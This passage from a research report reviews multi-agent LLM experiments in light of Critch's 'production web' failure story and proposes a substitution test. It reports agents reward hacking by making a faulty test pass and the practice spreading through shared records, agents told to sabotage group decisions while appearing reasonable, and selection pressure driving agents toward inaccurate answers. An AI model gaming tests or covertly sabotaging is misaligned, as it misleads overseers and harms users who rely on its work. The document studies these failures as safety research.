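In the 2023 version of the story, automated companies prefer automated partners, and this preference holds the production web together. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested a related preference: whether language models favor machine-written descriptions. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models describe the same items. The same models then compared a human description with a machine one and chose which product to recommend, which paper to put in a literature review or which film to buy.

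Models might choose machine-written text simply because it is better. As a check, 13 research assistants made some of the same choices without knowing who had written what:

| Items | Author of the machine text | People choosing it | Models choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
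| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products and disappears for film descriptions written by GPT-3.5. The human figures are rough because only six people judged each kind of item. The models' figures may be too low because some models tend to pick the first text. A model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of who wrote it, and picks the machine's text in 90% of the remaining cases, would score only 58% even when shown every pair in both orders.

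Laurito and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI-run firms gradually come to do business only with one another. This is very close to the production web, but none of their 31 references is to Critch. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of the study, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which quotes steps of the story from TASRA. At least one member of the team had therefore come across the story by the time the study appeared, but there is no documented use of it in the study.

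Yu (2025) objected in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that nobody told the models who had written each text, so they may not have been reacting to AI authorship as such. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to see whether each model favoured its own writing. Some models' texts appealed to every chooser, and some choosers liked machine text more than others did. After allowing for both, Żatuchin found that models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The data would almost certainly have revealed an effect of 5 points.

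The models therefore seem to prefer the same way of writing, which could keep companies that use different models trading with one another. But a human-run company can satisfy this preference by paying for a model to write its offers, a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". The tax would do more harm to people who can't afford a good model than to companies with human managers.

Critch and Russell explained the preference differently, saying that automated partners close deals faster. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about speed from a simulated market built at Microsoft. Agents for up to 100 customers look for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, question the agents of up to 300 businesses, receive offers and pay. A purchase has value to a customer only if it includes everything the customer asked for, and the customer's gain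 is that value minus the price.

When Bansal and colleagues gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash secured nearly the largest possible gains for customers. Agents did worse when they had more options. With GPT-5 running at minimal reasoning, customers' gains in the restaurant market were 44% lower when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three.

The agents also strongly favored fast replies. They accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. This preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still took the first offer 4.5 times as often as the third. A company that needed a day to reply would sell almost nothing in such a market.

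This fits Critch and Russell's account, but the experiment may exaggerate the effect. In a companion test of whether agents favour the top search result, the three businesses were identical. If they were also identical in the test of speed, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer. A trial with a slow seller who charges less would show whether agents choose speed over a lower price. The market also has no human-run sellers, and its businesses don't learn, fail or follow rivals in automating. Bansal and colleagues cite the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report but not Critch.

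*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) comes closer to the pressure to automate. It studies markets for services such as car repair, where customers can't judge what they need, and varies whether people or AI systems fill the different roles. Without legal liability, markets between people generally did better than markets with AI, yet sellers consistently gained from using language models. Each seller therefore has a reason to use them, even though this can make the whole market worse. Customers trusted AI less, but this effect faded when sellers were liable, which suggests that ordinary law can change the outcome.

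### Whether agents exhaust a shared resource

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave language models a problem like the story's exhaustion of farmland and water. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The remaining fish double at the end of each month, up to the 100-ton limit, but the stock collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. Each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each tries to take 12, a full lake falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and it is empty in the third. The agents talk between catches. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

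Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs of each version. GPT-4o did best, but its lake, pasture or river lasted the full 12 months in only 53.3% of runs. Most models never reached 12 months. Models that could work out a sustainable catch on their own kept the resource going much longer. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took too much made the resource last about four months longer on average, while preventing them from talking increased overuse by 22%.

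These models are now old, and their failures came largely from poor foresight. This supports Vanessa Kosoy's expectation that capable agents would find ways to cooperate. It supports Critch's story much less, because the companies in that story already understand how to run a business.

GovSim's agents also need the resource they use up, whereas the machines in the story don't need farmland. Researchers could reproduce this independence by giving the fishing agents another source of income and adding villagers who eat from the lake but have no boats, then measuring how long the villagers have enough to eat.

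Successors to GovSim have changed who makes the rules and who holds power. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents write rules as short computer programs and vote on them, in some cases when the lake can't feed all five. They readily draft rules that would save the group, including rules that expel a member, but almost never pass them. The boards in the production web also fail to adopt measures that would save the group, though the agents have more reason to refuse, because expulsion would harm a member far more than slower automation would harm a company. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all of GovSim's agents have the same role and the same right to fish, and studies groups with unequal power instead.

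The original GovSim paper cites ARCHES for the general point that multi-agent safety needs more work, but it does not cite the 2021 stories or TASRA. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund the paper, and one of its lead authors, Max Kleiman-Weiner, received the Foundation's grant on shared resources. GovSim therefore came out of cooperative AI rather than the production web stories.

### Whether selection erodes cooperation

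In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied how generosity changes when only the most successful agents survive. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, half of them may give units to a partner, who receives twice the amount given. Agents never meet the same partner again, but a donor can see how the partner has recently treated others, so generous agents can receive more from later donors. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most units survive, and six newcomers write their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. The process runs for ten generations.

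Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate and ended up much richer than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those of GPT-4o. The GPT-4o agents became less trusting over the generations. Results also varied between runs of the same model. Selection therefore did not always erode cooperation, and the outcome depended heavily on which agents took part. In what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), the outcome should depend little on which agents take part, although he never said that every competitive process is a RAAP.

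The paper's discussion of related work doesn't mention Critch's stories.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found a bleaker result with newer models. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games about shared costs and resources. In its model, users copied whichever agents earned the most. In large groups, selfish strategies took over in all three games and left everyone worse off. In groups of four, competition between groups partly preserved cooperation in two of the games. The model leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching to another agent, the kind of friction that the forum reviewer of Critch's post thought the stories neglected.

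*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) centres on bankruptcy, which drives selection in the production web but is absent from the two experiments above. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer hard arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differ only in their written instructions. Each starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer. One market fines an agent 500 for a mistake, while the other charges 1 unit for every token (fragment of text) the agent writes. When an agent goes bankrupt, a newcomer replaces it, using a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

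Both markets are harsh at first. Agents initially get 37% of answers right, so the average agent in the first market earns 100 and pays 315 in fines each round. It would have to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other market, the average agent writes 309 tokens and loses 209. The two populations adapted in opposite directions:

| Market | Correct answers, start and end | Tokens per answer, start and end |
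|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random removals, no payments | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Each figure is an average of ten runs. The changes in the market with random removals could be due to chance, but they suggest that rewording instructions tends to make agents more thorough. Selection in the token market outweighed any such tendency. By the end, its agents had instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", and in eight of the ten runs they all descended from one original agent.

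No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned to give worse answers. Nobody had rewarded wrong answers either. Accuracy collapsed because agents that show less working cost less and make more mistakes. This is the clearest demonstration so far of Critch's point that a process can do harm that none of the agents in it chose. Pilgrim and colleagues cite *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and the Foundation's 2025 report, but not Critch.

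The result depends on a market that pays 100 for a wrong answer. Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that is right one time in ten. The token market therefore resembles the end of the production web story, when companies no longer have to satisfy anyone, and can't show how an economy might reach that point.

### Whether a bad practice outlasts the agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a harmful practice continues when other agents take over. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models.

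Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the record still showed agents the code, which passed the faulty test, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it also cheated.

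New agents kept arriving in these experiments and taking up the practice, so it didn't depend on any individual agent, but it did depend on the model. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. A company could have ended the practice by switching models, so the process wasn't truly agent-agnostic.

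Cheating also depended on what agents could see. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was only 39%. Cheating persisted mainly through the shared record and the agents' memory of earlier work, so clearing both would probably do more to stop it than replacing the agents and keeping the record.

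Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents, a quarter of the network, were always honest. On one problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating was at 12% after three rounds. So their example alone didn't stop the spread. Vaid ran no networks without the honest agents, so we can't tell how much they slowed it. On a different problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, even with a cheater in the network.

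These agents don't compete for business, and none of them goes bankrupt for being honest. Cheating spreads among them by imitation, whereas Critch expected competitive pressure to keep his processes going. An agent in a real market would have both reasons to cheat. Vaid cites the Foundation's 2025 report but not Critch.

### Experiments that start from the stories

Two proposals do refer to Critch's ideas. In *The need for multi-agent experiments*, Soto (2024) praises Critch's attempt to write concrete stories of multipolar failure and calls for large simulations of societies of AI agents. Researchers could use these to test which forms of government, audits and ways of negotiating best prevent concentration of power or the selection of vengeful agents. Soto disagrees with Kosoy's more hopeful view and estimates a 65% chance that highly intelligent AI systems, each aligned with its principal,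 would not automatically resolve catastrophic conflicts.

According to Soto, the main difficulty is that results from short, simple experiments may not carry over to the real world. Making a simulation more realistic, for instance by giving the agents internet access, could also make it dangerous. In the comments, someone suggested using a video game that already has human players. Someone replied that this had been Critch's original idea for his company Encultured AI, before it turned to health technology.

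Soto's post contains no experiment and counts as a mention under the grades of uptake. Progress since then has been slow. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, which describes one of the foundation's funding areas, still identifies the lack of realistic and reproducible testbeds as the bottleneck.

A September 2025 proposal for system-level safety evaluations uses Critch's concept more directly. It calls for tests of whole social processes, which it describes with explicit reference to RAAPs. It also distinguishes processes that harm society from those that defend it, a distinction Critch's post only implies. Peer review is an example of the defensive kind, because it should filter out bad research whoever the reviewers are.

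They also ran a small trial in which ten agents decided together how to invest shared resources over 30 rounds, by direct votes, through elected representatives or by delegating their votes. The researchers told between 0% and 90% of the agents to sabotage the group while appearing reasonable. These institutions broke down only when there were very many saboteurs. However, the saboteurs tended to drift back towards cooperation despite their instructions, so the institutions may have looked robust because few agents were actually attacking them.

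This early trial is the most direct empirical test of the RAAP idea, and the only one discussed here that varies how many agents work against a process. But it concerns democratic decisions, with no competing firms, so the production web itself remains untested. The proposal gives no figures, and the full protocols were planned for a later paper.

*Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* argues that experiments like these, which use toy games and current models, can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. It recommends studying particular properties of agents instead, including some that appear only when agents interact. Vaid's results partly support this recommendation, because they depended heavily on the choice of model. But showing that a process is agent-agnostic requires an experiment that replaces the agents with different ones, because a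 list of agents' properties can't reveal it.

Existing tests also focus mostly on miscoordination, a failure that the production web doesn't have. Of the 32 papers covered in a LessWrong post, *survey of multi agent llm evaluations*, 26 measure miscoordination and five measure collusion.

### A substitution test

The following test is this report's own suggestion. It is meant to find out whether a harmful trend returns after someone replaces or aligns some of the agents behind it.

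1. Build a simulated market in which automated firms grow food, generate power, supply materials and make machines. Include people who work, buy food, own shares and vote on rules.
2. Run the market until a harmful trend is clear, such as a steady fall in the amount of food people can afford.
3. Save the market at that point and make several identical copies. Leave one copy alone. In the others, replace the software of some firms, either with a different model or with software that puts people's food supply first.
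4. Let all the copies continue under the same conditions, and repeat the whole procedure enough times to separate the effect from chance.

The experiment measures the gap between the altered markets and the untouched one. Suppose people in the untouched market can afford 60% of the food they could at the start, and replacing a third of the firms' software raises this to 80%, a gap of 20 points. If the figures 50 rounds later are 40% and 42%, the gap is down to 2 points and 90% of the benefit is gone. At that rate, the benefit halves about every 15 rounds. If the later figures are instead 40% and 60%, the gap is still 20 points, and aligning a third of the firms has made a lasting difference. Researchers should compare the markets before either reaches bottom, because once both have collapsed there is little difference left to measure.

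Repeating the test with 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the firms would show how much interference it takes to stop the trend, which Critch's definition does not specify. If the trend returned with every model, it would be agent-agnostic, at least among those models. If it returned with only one, the remedy would be to stop using that model.

Another copy of the market should keep all its agents but change a rule, for example by setting a minimum time for closing a deal. Critch would expect this to work better than replacing a third of the agents, and his critics would expect the opposite. Researchers could also look for the control loop that Critch thinks such processes have. The trend might return because aligned firms go bankrupt, because their owners give up and reset the software, or because the software learns bad behavior from its trading partners. Researchers could block these causes one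 at a time to see which of them brings the trend back.

The existing studies each contain some of the necessary parts:

| Study | Do agents trade? | Do copies of successful agents replace failed ones? | Do researchers change the mix of agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Yes | No | Only between separate markets |
| Piatti and colleagues | No, they share a resource | No | One greedy newcomer |
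| Vallinder and Hughes | No, they make gifts | Roughly; newcomers learn from survivors | Only between separate societies |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Vaid | No, they share code | No | Planted honest agents; several models |

In a GovSim experiment, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish for three months and then added a fifth that pursued only its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, though in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. The experiment shows how well a good practice withstands a bad agent. This is the reverse of the substitution test and of the question raised by the production web, which is how well a bad practice would withstand good agents.

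The market by Pilgrim and colleagues comes closest overall, because it has bankruptcy, replacement and a comparison without selection. It would be easy to extend because the code is public. Researchers could take the token market after 25 rounds and give seven of its 20 agents instructions from the accurate population. The share of correct answers would rise from 10% to about 39%. But an accurate agent writes about 443 tokens per answer and earns 100, so it loses 343 tokens a round and goes bankrupt in the third round. A terse agent loses about 60 tokens a round and lasts 17 rounds. Copies of the terse agents would then replace the bankrupt agents, and accuracy would probably be back near 10% within a few rounds.

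Such a result would really show a bad trend continuing even though a third of the agents are aligned, but it would be fairly trivial, because the researchers' fixed price list makes it almost inevitable. In an actual economy, people who received useless answers would refuse to pay, complain or demand a new rule, so the test needs prices and rules that people can change.

It also needs people who depend on the market, which none of these studies has. Their customers are other programs or fixed payment rules, so no person goes without anything when the agents fail. Adding simulated people would solve only part of the problem, because the researchers or a language model would decide when those people strike, boycott or vote for a shutdown. Both Piatti and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues suggest bringing human participants into their simulations. In a substitution test, participants could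 earn real money only while the market kept them supplied, and could vote at any time to slow it down or shut it off at a cost to themselves. The sums would be small, but researchers could see whether people notice a gradual decline, and whether they vote while stopping the market would still cost them less than letting it run.
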